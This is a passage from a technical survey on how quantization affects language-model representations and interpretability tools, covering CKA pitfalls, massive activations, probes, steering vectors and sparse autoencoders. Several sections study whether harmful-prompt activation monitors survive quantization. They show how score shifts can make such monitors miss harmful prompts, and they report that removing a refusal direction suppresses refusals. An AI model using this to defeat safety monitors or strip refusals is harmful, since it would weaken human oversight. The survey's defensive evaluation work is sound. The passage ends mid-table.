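where s is the sum of the singular values of HᵀH′. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites a 1966 paper by Peter Schönemann for the solution. If HᵀH′ = UΣVᵀ, the best Q is UVᵀ. The distance ignores rotation but not scale, unless one first divides each table by its length. The ratio s / (‖H‖ ‖H′‖) gives a matching similarity score, with 1 for a perfect fit. In the example where A and C trade places, the squared distance is 10 both before and after fitting, so no rotation brings the clouds any closer.

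**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It computes the distance between every pair of tokens in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances. Jeong's comparison of 190 emotion pairs used this method. With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotation, overall scale or a common shift. With a rank correlation, it is also unaffected by any change that keeps the distances in the same order. Some versions measure similarity by correlating two tokens' coordinates, which can make RSA sensitive to rotation (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*).

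**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds one direction in each space such that the tokens' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual summary is the mean of these correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either space doesn't change them, even if it stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others.

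Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by any invertible linear map is useless when the hidden states have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. For example, such a map can send two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to almost any other two points in the plane. It can likewise send 500 tokens in 4,096 dimensions almost anywhere, so CCA would give perfect correlations between a bf16 model and a 2-bit model that produces nonsense.

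Two variants of CCA are meant to limit the problem. SVCCA keeps only the main directions before running CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the pairs that account for more of the original activations. Kornblith and colleagues compared CKA, CCA and both variants on ten small image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. This layer had the highest similarity 99.3% of the time with CKA, 1.4% with mean CCA, 11.1% with PWCCA and 15.1% with the better version of SVCCA. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, the architecture behind language models, where every score did reasonably well.

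### The cost of ignoring rotation

Networks from separate training runs don't share coordinates, so a score for comparing them has to ignore rotation, as CKA does. For a PTQ pair, this is a drawback, because if the quantizer rotated the hidden space, every frozen probe and steering vector would fail but CKA would still be exactly 1.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) computes both CKA and cosine similarity because, after a pure rotation, CKA would stay near 1 however far the cosine similarity fell. For a PTQ pair, the first measures computed should be the cosine similarity between each token's two hidden states and the relative error used in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* The two models' coordinates already match, so neither measure needs any invariance. If the hidden states agree closely on both measures for every token, a shared rotation is impossible.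 If they differ greatly while CKA is close to 1, the likely causes are a rotation, a common shift or a change of scale.

Plain cosine can also miss changes in the part of a hidden state that is specific to its token. Hidden states are usually anisotropic, which means they spread unevenly over the available directions and often share a long common component. Suppose this component has length 10 and each token's specific part has length 1. If quantization replaced every specific part with an unrelated one, the cosine between the old and new states would still be about 100/101, or 0.99.

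Subtracting the bf16 mean from both tables before computing the cosine removes the common component but keeps any shift between the checkpoints. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also centres hidden states first.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the bf16 hidden states have variance 1 in each of *d* directions, and quantization adds independent noise with variance r² in each. With plenty of tokens, the covariance between the two sets of states is the identity matrix I, and the covariance of the quantized states is (1 + r²)I. Since ‖I‖² = d,

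CKA = d / (√d × (1 + r²)√d) = 1 / (1 + r²).

For a relative error of 0.22, which is in the range measured for Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, this gives a CKA of 0.95. The score falls slowly at first because it depends on the square of the error. A relative error of 0.10 gives a CKA of 0.99, and noise as strong as the signal still gives a CKA of 0.5.

Now suppose that one direction has variance 10,000 and the other 99 have variance 1. Quantization leaves the large direction alone and replaces everything in the other 99 with unrelated noise of the same size. Only the large direction contributes to the numerator:

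CKA = 10,000² / (10,000² + 99) ≈ 0.999999.

The quantized model has lost 99 of its 100 directions, yet CKA is higher than in the first example, where every direction was largely intact. The table shows how the other measures respond and includes a uniform random rotation for comparison. The RSA figures assume that the states are normally distributed and that RSA is computed as a correlation between squared distances.

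| Measure | Random rotation of the whole cloud | Even noise, relative size 0.22 | 99 small directions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (0 is best) | about 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Relative error is also low in the last column, because the large direction makes up nearly all of the hidden state's length. Procrustes similarity weights directions by their variance, while CKA weights them by variance squared, so the Procrustes shortfall from 1 is about 10,000 times larger than CKA's, though still small. Only CCA shows the loss clearly, because it counts all directions equally.

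That doesn't make CCA the best choice, because it would score just as low if the 99 directions had contained nothing the model uses. No similarity score can distinguish these cases, so the separate check of each probe direction is still necessary.

### Massive activations

Something like the second example occurs in real models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers in a model's hidden states can be 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these massive activations appear in only two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token of a text and at the first full stop or line break.

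The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence for this. Setting them to zero severely damages the model, but replacing them with their average value does little harm. They also stay roughly constant through most of the middle layers, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. They seem to be fixed offsets that the model needs, rather than information about the text.

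A few very large activations can keep CKA near 1 even when quantization changes many other directions. Suppose first tokens make up 1% of the sample and have the value 1,000 in one coordinate, while the rest have values near 0. The variance of that coordinate is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, almost the same as in the second example. If quantization replaced 4,000 other directions of variance 1 with noise, CKA would still be 0.99996, only because first tokens still differ from the rest.

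Massive activations can also lower the score. If 10,000 tokens have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, a typical token lies at a distance of 10 from the mean. Moving one token by 1,000 and leaving the rest unchanged lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.1.

A quantized model might produce such a jump. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) traces massive activations to a single channel in the input of one MLP. When that channel's value is large enough (or small enough, depending on the model), the MLP's output contains massive activations. If the channel's value at some token is close to that threshold, rounding the weights could move it across, making a massive activation appear or vanish there. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to inspect individual tokens before interpreting a low CKA as general damage.

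### Changing the score without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove a general result about such moves. Shift one group of points by an ever larger distance, in any direction, and leave the others in place. The CKA between the original and altered clouds approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / average ‖h‖²) × √D,

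where ρ is the smaller group's share of the points, m is that group's mean before the move, and h is a point's original position. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which estimates how many directions the cloud really occupies. It is 100 for 100 equal variances but only 1.02 for the cloud with one dominant direction. For the single moved token above, the limit is about 0.001.

Moving points can lower CKA without affecting what a network can do with them. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved a group of points in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and altered points fell towards 0, but a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy.

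They also trained the network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they pushed the similarity between all layers as high as possible, and to 85.4% when they pushed it as low as possible. They could make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. In one of the altered networks, the training had moved part of a single class far from everything else, which is broadly consistent with the theorem.

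Rounding weights isn't meant to manipulate CKA, so these experiments don't show that the scores of 4-bit models are wrong. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter such transformations. In language models, however, massive activations already form a small group of points far from the rest, and the CKA score depends heavily on how those points change.

A high CKA score can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared three image networks: one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for classification.

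### Too few tokens

CKA is biased upwards when the hidden states have many dimensions and the sample has few tokens. Murphy and colleagues give an approximation for unrelated random data. When both tables have P columns and N rows, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

Two tables of random numbers with 4,096 dimensions would score 0.89 with 500 tokens, 0.5 with 4,096 tokens, and about 0.04 with 100,000 tokens. The bias is usually smaller for real hidden states because they vary mostly in a limited number of directions. Replacing P, the number of dimensions, with the participation ratio gives a better estimate. For a participation ratio of 50 and 500 tokens, the estimated bias is about 0.09.

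The bias also makes two related models look more similar than they are. In the first worked example, noise of relative size 0.22 gave a CKA of 0.95 with unlimited tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 tokens, the expected score for the same noise is about 0.995, and noise as strong as the signal would give about 0.95 instead of 0.5.

The cause is the diagonal of HHᵀ, which holds each token's inner product with itself. These entries are always positive, and when there are many dimensions they are far larger than the others, so the two tables resemble each other whatever the tokens are. The debiased version of CKA corrects for this and ranges from −1 to 1. When Murphy and colleagues compared a table of random numbers with others of up to 250,000 columns, ordinary CKA rose towards 1, while the debiased score stayed at about 0.

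They also compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely lowered ordinary CKA, but the debiased score dropped to zero. The same control is easy to run on two checkpoints by shuffling the rows of H′ and recomputing the score. If the score stays well above zero, the sample is too small for ordinary CKA.

### Making the score more informative

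Several precautions reduce these problems:

- **Separate the unusual positions.** Leave out the first token of each text and any other position with massive activations. In an unfamiliar model, a list of the longest hidden-state vectors will show where they are.
- **Recompute the score without the dominant coordinates.** One can either drop them or standardize, which means dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the bf16 model. In the second worked example, standardizing lowers CKA from 0.999999 to 0.01. It also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, which may contain little but noise, so the original score belongs next to the new one.
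- **Use the debiased estimator**, with the shuffled control beside it.
- **Report several measures.** Davari and colleagues recommend this, and suggest Procrustes distance as one that is simple to interpret. As Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observe, common measures often disagree on basic questions. For a PTQ pair, relative error, centred cosine, CKA and Procrustes distance make a reasonable set.

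Coordinates should be dropped or standardized only in the recorded tables, because removing massive activations while the model runs would break it. As with *k*, the bf16 checkpoint alone should determine the choice of coordinates.

Another advantage of Procrustes distance over CKA is that it obeys the triangle inequality. If a bf16 model is within distance 1 of its 8-bit version, and the 8-bit version is within distance 2 of the 4-bit version, the bf16 and 4-bit models are at most 3 apart.

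### CKA scores of quantized models

In their factual-recall study, Zhou and colleagues computed linear CKA between Llama-3.1-8B and its GPTQ versions for every pair of layers, at the last token of the subject's name. At 4 bits, matching layers had high scores, only slightly below those at 8 bits. At 2 bits, almost all the scores were close to zero. Small-sample bias can't have contributed much to the high 4-bit scores, since it would have raised the 2-bit scores too. The comparison used one position per prompt, which largely avoids the contrast between first tokens and the rest.

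The high 4-bit scores show that the strongest directions survived, but weaker ones may not have. On the facts the 4-bit model got wrong, the outputs of its MLP blocks had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (an angle of 37°). The full hidden state can look better preserved than a single block's output, because it also contains everything that earlier layers added. Even in the 2-bit model, the layer outputs kept some of their structure when the outputs of the individual attention and MLP blocks had lost theirs.

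Zhang, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *CKA-Guided Modular Quantization*, put CKA to practical use. Their method, from December 2025, chooses a rounding method separately for each layer. The candidates are GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant, which rescales activations and weights so that outliers in the activations do less damage. The procedure runs from the first layer to the last:

1. Run the original layer on the original model's input to get the target output.
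2. Quantize the layer with each candidate method, and run each version on the output of the layers already quantized.
3. Keep the version whose output has the highest CKA with the target, and move on to the next layer.

CKA is measured on the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream, so that the earlier contents of the stream don't mask the damage from quantization. The chosen methods alternated irregularly through the layers, and no single method was best everywhere. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (lower is better).

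| Version | C4 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 12.28 | 6.41 |
| GPTQ | 14.12 | 8.81 |
| AWQ | 13.56 | 8.12 |
| SmoothQuant | 13.64 | 7.32 |
| SpinQuant | 13.39 | 7.48 |
| Mixture chosen by CKA | 12.72 | 6.89 |

The mixture also had the lowest perplexity of the quantized versions on the other four models tested. On school maths problems, Llama-3-8B scored 74.3% with the mixture and 73.6% with SpinQuant, the best single method. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 77.1% with the mixture and 77.2% with SpinQuant. The paper reports larger gains at 3 bits, but the table's caption labels those results "predicted".

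These results suggest that CKA is useful for ranking candidate methods for the same layer on the same text, which is easier than certifying that a finished model is undamaged. The dominant directions affect all the candidates' scores in much the same way, so small differences between scores can still be informative. CKA's invariance to rotation is not a problem here because none of the three methods rotates a layer's output.

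The gain also depends on which methods are available. When only GPTQ and AWQ were available, the mixture reached a perplexity of 13.55 on C4, practically the same as AWQ alone.

Zhang and colleagues offer another experiment as evidence that a low CKA indicates real damage. They took the layer with the lowest score, fitted a matrix that maps its quantized outputs back to the original ones, and merged that matrix into the weights. CKA rose, perplexity fell and accuracy on maths problems improved. But the fit minimized the squared error of the outputs, so relative error must have improved too, and the experiment can't show which measure better indicates damage. The paper's comparisons vary the set of rounding methods but not the rule for choosing among them. Choosing from the same three methods by relative error would show whether CKA has any advantage over that simpler measure.

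## Checking probes, steering vectors and sparse features

Whole-space scores such as CKA can miss the loss of low-variance directions. Researchers usually care about a few directions whose meaning they know, such as the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and they can avoid this problem by testing those directly. The examples are also labeled, so researchers can measure the damage as missed detections and false alarms, which are easier to interpret than a similarity score.

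### Frozen and refitted tests

A frozen test applies a probe, steering vector or feature dictionary fitted on the bf16 checkpoint, unchanged, to the quantized model to see whether it still works. A refitted test repeats the fitting on the quantized model's hidden states and compares the result with the original, to see whether the model still represents a property along the same direction. A quantized model can pass either test and fail the other.

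| Frozen tool | Refitted tool | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works, same direction | the property has stayed where it was |
| works | works, different direction | several directions separate the examples, or the fit is noisy |
| fails | works, different direction | the information is still there but has moved |
| fails | works, same direction | all the scores have shifted or shrunk |
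| fails | fails | the information is gone, or this kind of tool can no longer read it |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from a hidden state h and flags the prompt when s is above 0. If quantization adds an error e to the hidden state, the score changes by w·e. Suppose harmful prompts score around 2, harmless ones score around −1, and the error lowers every score by 2.5. Harmful prompts now score around −0.5, so the probe misses them even though they still score higher than the harmless ones.

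Probes are usually measured by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC can't detect a shift that moves all the scores by the same amount. Varshney simulated such a shift on artificial data. AUC stayed at 0.804, while accuracy at the original threshold fell from 74% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, AUC fell, and resetting the threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy.

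Plotting the quantized model's scores against the bf16 model's scores for the same texts distinguishes the two problems. A pure shift gives a line with slope 1 that misses the origin, and a weaker signal gives a slope below 1. But the slope can understate the weakening. In the simulation, it was 0.69 when the signal had shrunk to 0.6 of its original size.

### Frozen probes on quantized models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the largest direct test of frozen probes. Duan trained probes on the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them without retraining to quantized and fine-tuned versions. The probes were trained for four properties: harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. Each probe read the hidden state at the last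 token of the prompt, in one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions of every probe.

| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Tests where AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 or NF4 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
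| Fine-tuning on an NF4 model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that add to its weights. The LoRA rows are a positive control because they show that the test can detect a failing probe. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the information.

The first row pools INT8 with NF4, which could hide a worse result at 4 bits. But only seven of the 480 tests showed large drops. Even if all seven were in NF4 tests, the rate at 4 bits would be 7 in 240, or 2.9%.

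This is good evidence that quantized models still rank examples correctly along these directions. It is weaker evidence that a deployed monitor would keep working, because shifts in the average hidden state don't affect AUC, and *Anosognosia in LLMs* suggests that such shifts occur. Anyone using a fixed threshold should therefore remeasure the false-alarm rate on the quantized model.

### How much refitted directions vary by chance

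The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one class's average hidden state from the other's. Even without quantization, two samples of prompts give slightly different directions. Varshney derives how closely the two directions should agree.

Suppose there are *n* prompts per class and the true class averages are a distance δ apart. Within a class, hidden states vary with standard deviation σ in each of *d* dimensions. Split the prompts into halves and compute a direction from each half. Each direction is the true difference plus random noise, with an average squared length of 4dσ²/n. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the inner product of the two directions is still δ² on average. The expected cosine is therefore about

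δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, ρ was between 33 and 61, depending on the layer. With 256 prompts per class, the formula gives cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, and the measured values were within 0.001 of these.

Varshney applies the formula to a published cosine of 0.996 between the original and quantized refusal directions of Llama-2-7B, and objects that it was published without a sample size. The source of the figure, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), does report using 128 prompts per class to fit directions. If the cosine comes from those prompts, and ρ carries over from the smaller model, directions fitted on two halves of the prompts should have a cosine between 0.967 and 0.987, depending on how ρ is adjusted for the larger number of dimensions.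 The published 0.996 is above this range, so under these assumptions quantization changed the direction less than a change of prompts would have.

### Steering vectors refitted at each precision

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, compared steering vectors in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at FP16, INT8 and NF4 precision. One set of vectors made the text more positive or negative, and another made the reasoning longer or shorter. They computed each vector as the average difference between contrasting examples, such as positive and negative texts. They did this separately at each precision using the same examples, and repeated everything five times with new examples.

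The INT8 vectors had cosines of 0.989 to 0.998 with their FP16 counterparts, or angles of roughly 4 to 9°. The NF4 vectors had cosines of 0.945 to 0.990, or roughly 8 to 19°. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest NF4 cosines, from 0.945 to 0.962. These changes are hard to judge without a noise floor. The five repetitions could provide one, since the cosine between FP16 vectors from different sets of examples would show how much the vectors depend on the choice of examples.

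Bhandari and Wade also asked whether steering does more harm to a quantized model's other abilities. A fixed steering strength would be a poor basis for comparison, because the same push might change one model's writing more than another's. They therefore compared the models at equal effect:

1. Increase the steering strength step by step and measure how much the sentiment changes.
2. Find the strength that produces a set fraction, usually half, of the largest effect.
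3. Measure accuracy on GSM8K maths problems at that strength, and subtract it from the accuracy without steering. The result is the cost of steering.
4. Subtract the FP16 model's cost from the quantized model's cost.

The table gives the final difference, with 90% confidence intervals. A positive number means that steering degraded the quantized model more. Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to call the degradation equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero.

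| Model | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.011 (−0.039 to 0.016) | 0.014 (−0.016 to 0.043) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 (−0.039 to 0.063) | 0.012 (−0.055 to 0.079) |
| Mistral-7B | −0.024 (−0.070 to 0.022) | −0.080 (−0.135 to −0.024) |
| All three | −0.010 (−0.026 to 0.007) | −0.017 (−0.067 to 0.033) |

The pooled INT8 result meets the criterion for equivalence. The NF4 result is inconclusive because its interval extends past 0.03 on both sides. Both results are provisional because the planned analysis covers more models and behaviours.

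Steering appears to lower Mistral's GSM8K accuracy less under NF4 than at full precision, but this is probably because the accuracy was already low before steering. NF4 alone had reduced it from 0.545 to 0.365, while the other models, including Gemma-2-9B, lost only 2 to 5 percentage points. Mistral's steering vectors still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.945 with the originals, so a well-preserved direction is little evidence that the rest of the model is intact. Quantization can also change more than maths performance. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) describes an implanted preference that shifted at 4 bits while the model stayed fluent.

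The length vectors behaved much the same at all three precisions. Steering towards longer reasoning worked gradually, until the model began to ramble without stopping. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut it by at most 12 to 30%, and steering harder made the model return nothing. Quantization didn't remove these limits or make them much tighter.

### Transferring a steering map to a 4-bit model

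Bhandari and Wade always steered each model with its own vector and left the frozen test for later work. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) ran both tests on Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, steering the models to write less toxic text.

Makarov compared the mean-difference vector with a more elaborate steering map. The mapping method sorts the hidden states of toxic and non-toxic comments into clusters and pairs each toxic cluster with similar non-toxic ones. Each toxic cluster gets its own displacement, from its centre towards its paired non-toxic clusters. During generation, every token receives a mixture of these displacements, weighted towards the nearest clusters. With one cluster per class, the map reduces to the mean-difference vector.

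Refitting on the NF4 model moved a typical map's average push by 11 to 13% of its length, about as much as it moved the mean-difference vector. Refitting on the INT8 model moved the average push by 2 to 3%. For comparison, Makarov also refitted the maps at full precision, using either different random starting points for the clustering or random 80% subsets of the data. The NF4 shift was 2 to 4 times as large as the larger shift from these two controls.

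Makarov points out that this noise floor is too low because two 80% subsets share most of their data. If individual points have variance v, the difference between the average of an 80% subset and the average of all N points has variance (1/0.8 − 1)v/N, or 0.25v/N. The difference between the averages of two separate samples of N points has variance 2v/N, which is eight times as large. Fresh data would therefore move the push about √8, or 2.8, times as far as a subset does, which makes the NF4 shift only 0.7 to 1.5 times the effect of collecting new comments.

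Steering still worked on the quantized models. At the highest strength, the best-performing map removed 88 to 92% of their toxicity, whether Makarov transferred it from full precision or refitted it. On NF4, Makarov compared transferred and refitted versions of four kinds of map on both models at three strengths. For three of the four, including the mean-difference vector, none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The 95% intervals still allow for transfer adding some toxicity, up to 14% of what remains after steering with the mean-difference vector. The fourth map ignored cluster sizes, and changing the clustering's random starting point changed the map about as much as NF4 did. Its refitted version did worse than the transferred one in four of six comparisons, probably because of an unlucky fit.

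The experiment used small models and automatic toxicity scores, and Makarov refitted each map only once. Still, it shows that a frozen steering tool can work about as well as a refitted one even when the direction has measurably moved. There is little other evidence on this. Varshney generated 45,000 responses to test frozen refusal directions, but withheld the refusal rates because nobody had checked the automatic refusal detector against human judgement. Varshney does report that removing the direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful prompts at every precision. Adding the direction normally causes refusals, but at every precision the largest steering strength, scaled to the length of the hidden state, reduced refusals of harmless prompts to zero, perhaps because the output had become incoherent.

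### Sparse features read with a frozen dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a hidden state into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W_E h + b_E) and ĥ = W_D z + b_D.

The encoder turns the hidden state h into a list of feature readings z, and the function σ sets small readings to zero. The decoder uses the readings to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training keeps the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while penalizing the total size of the readings, which pushes most of them to zero.

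In the paper on perplexity and feature damage, Duan ran the original and quantized versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on the same tokens and measured their features with published sparse autoencoders, which were kept frozen. Each feature's score is the correlation between its activations in the two versions. Duan counts a feature as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, damaged if it is below 0.5, and degraded in between. The Gemma-2-2B results cover 500,000 tokens and the 7,144 features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens.

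| Weights | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| INT7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| INT6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| INT5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| INT4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

In Pythia-70M, 62.4% of features survived at INT6 and 14.5% at INT4. Comparing the 16-bit model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the pipeline does not create differences on its own.

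Duan mainly argues that perplexity can hide feature damage. At INT7, perplexity improved while 18.7% of the features degraded. That damage is mild, but the argument is plausible because perplexity depends only on the output. The improvement is questionable, however, because the 16-bit Gemma had a perplexity of 458 on WikiText-2, compared with about 6 for Llama-3-8B. Duan explains that the test cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, which removes context, but a second test with long overlapping windows still gave 46. These values suggest that something was wrong with the setup, perhaps a missing start token, so the small gain at INT7 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

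The percentages also depend on the cut-offs. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance in a feature's readings unexplained. For Pythia at INT6, lowering the survival threshold to 0.8 raises the survival rate from 62% to 80%, and raising it to 0.95 lowers the rate to 44%. Plotting all the correlations would avoid the need to choose a cut-off.

Quantization damaged weak features most. Duan ranked Gemma's features by their highest reading in the 16-bit model. At INT6, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, damaged largely the same features when it raised perplexity by a similar amount. Whether a feature survives therefore seems to depend mainly on how strong its signal is relative to the disturbance, regardless of what causes it.

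The INT4 row almost certainly overstates how much common 4-bit formats affect a model's features. Duan used round-to-nearest with one scale for each output channel, which can cover thousands of weights, whereas NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 weights. In Gemma, the quantized weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.981 with the originals at INT4 and 0.996 at INT5. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* also reported about 0.996 for NVFP4. This comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the INT5 row, where 28% of features survived and 6% were damaged, is the better guide to NVFP4.

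### When the dictionary is the problem

A frozen SAE's reading can also change a lot when the model has changed very little. Gemma's published SAEs use JumpReLU, a function that sets a reading to zero below a threshold and leaves it unchanged above. If a feature has a threshold of 5 and quantization lowers its value from 5.2 to 4.8, its reading drops from 5.2 to 0. This would most affect features that rarely rise far above their thresholds, which fits the finding that weak features are fragile.

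One can check for this without training by correlating the encoder's values before the threshold as well as after it. If a feature correlates at 0.98 before and 0.80 after, the threshold accounts for most of the apparent damage.

A refitted test would require training a new SAE on the quantized model. But Duan cites earlier research in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. A mismatch between the old and new dictionaries would therefore mean little without a baseline, such as the mismatch between two SAEs trained on the bf16 model. Gupte and colleagues compared frozen and retrained SAEs on pruned, but not quantized, versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and found that the two kinds of SAE performed similarly on a set of standard benchmarks.

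### Reconstruction under NF4

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, tests frozen SAEs on Gemma 3 models quantized to a common 4-bit format. It measures the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the variation in the hidden states that the SAE fails to rebuild.

| Model | bf16 | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
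| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

Quantization had almost no effect on the FVU, even though the post found that it moved the hidden states by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's own error on the bf16 model. Movement of that size could in principle have changed the FVU.

This result can be consistent with Duan's because the two measures test different things. FVU compares the rebuilt state with the quantized model's state, not with the bf16 state for the same token. An SAE can rebuild the hidden state for "Spanish" as well as the one for "French", so FVU would be low even if quantization had turned one into the other. Duan's correlation would catch the swap because it compares the same feature on the same token in both models. The post similarly describes good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for finding features.

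An FVU of 0.004 is also very low, perhaps partly because a few directions have enormous variance. As with CKA, reconstructing those directions well would be enough for a good score. The movement caused by quantization was only on the order of 1% of the total variance, which is consistent with this explanation. Reports of FVU should therefore include a version computed after standardizing the coordinates.

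### Dead, salient and redundant neurons

It also makes sense to check an MLP's individual neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) examined neurons in the first, middle and last layers of six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using NF4 as the 4-bit format.

The first check was whether rounding creates more dead neurons, which stay close to zero on every input in a dataset. The number of dead neurons hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons were dead at all three precisions. In the first layer of Phi-2, the share was 21.5%. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost none at any precision.

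Salient neurons are those that contribute most to a prediction. Singh and Sajjad estimated contributions with integrated gradients, a standard attribution method, and counted the neurons whose score exceeded 80% of the highest score on at least one question.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
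| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that quantization increases the number of salient neurons in small models and reduces it in larger ones, with Llama as an exception. With five models and one exception, this pattern could easily be chance. The two small models also changed more at 8 bits than at 4, although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller (17 times smaller for the weights in Varshney's experiment). The 8-bit method also rounds most activations, so the two methods differ in more than bit width, but random variation seems a likely explanation. The largest change, in Mistral at 4 bits, came almost entirely from the first layer, where the number of salient neurons fell from 513 to 142. This measurement would be worth repeating with other questions.

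To measure redundancy, they counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation above 0.8. In Phi-2, the count fell from about 907,000 pairs at 16 bits to 749,000 at 8 bits and 782,000 at 4. In Llama-2-7B, it rose from about 21,600 to 24,100 at 8 bits and 23,300 at 4. In both models, the count again changed more at 8 bits than at 4.

All of these are counts, and a count can stay the same while its members change. If 1,000 neurons are salient before quantization and 1,000 after, the two sets may share few members. Listing the salient neurons at each precision would allow a direct comparison. The difference between lists from two samples of questions at 16 bits would give the noise floor.

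### Why averaged directions look more stable than single features

Refitted steering vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.945 with the originals under NF4, and frozen probes lost almost no AUC. But Duan found that most sparse features did not survive at INT5 and INT4. Duan's cruder rounding explains some of the difference. Averaging and signal strength probably explain much of the rest, though none of these studies tests this.

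Take a hidden state of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, and suppose that quantization adds an error of length 22 in a random direction for each token. Along any one direction, the typical error is 22/√4,096, or about 0.34. Suppose also that the average hidden states of two classes of text are 20 apart. If one refits this difference from *n* texts per class, with one hidden state from each text, the random errors partly cancel. The expected cosine between the old and new directions is about

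20 / √(20² + 2 × 22²/n).

| Texts per class | Cosine with the original direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
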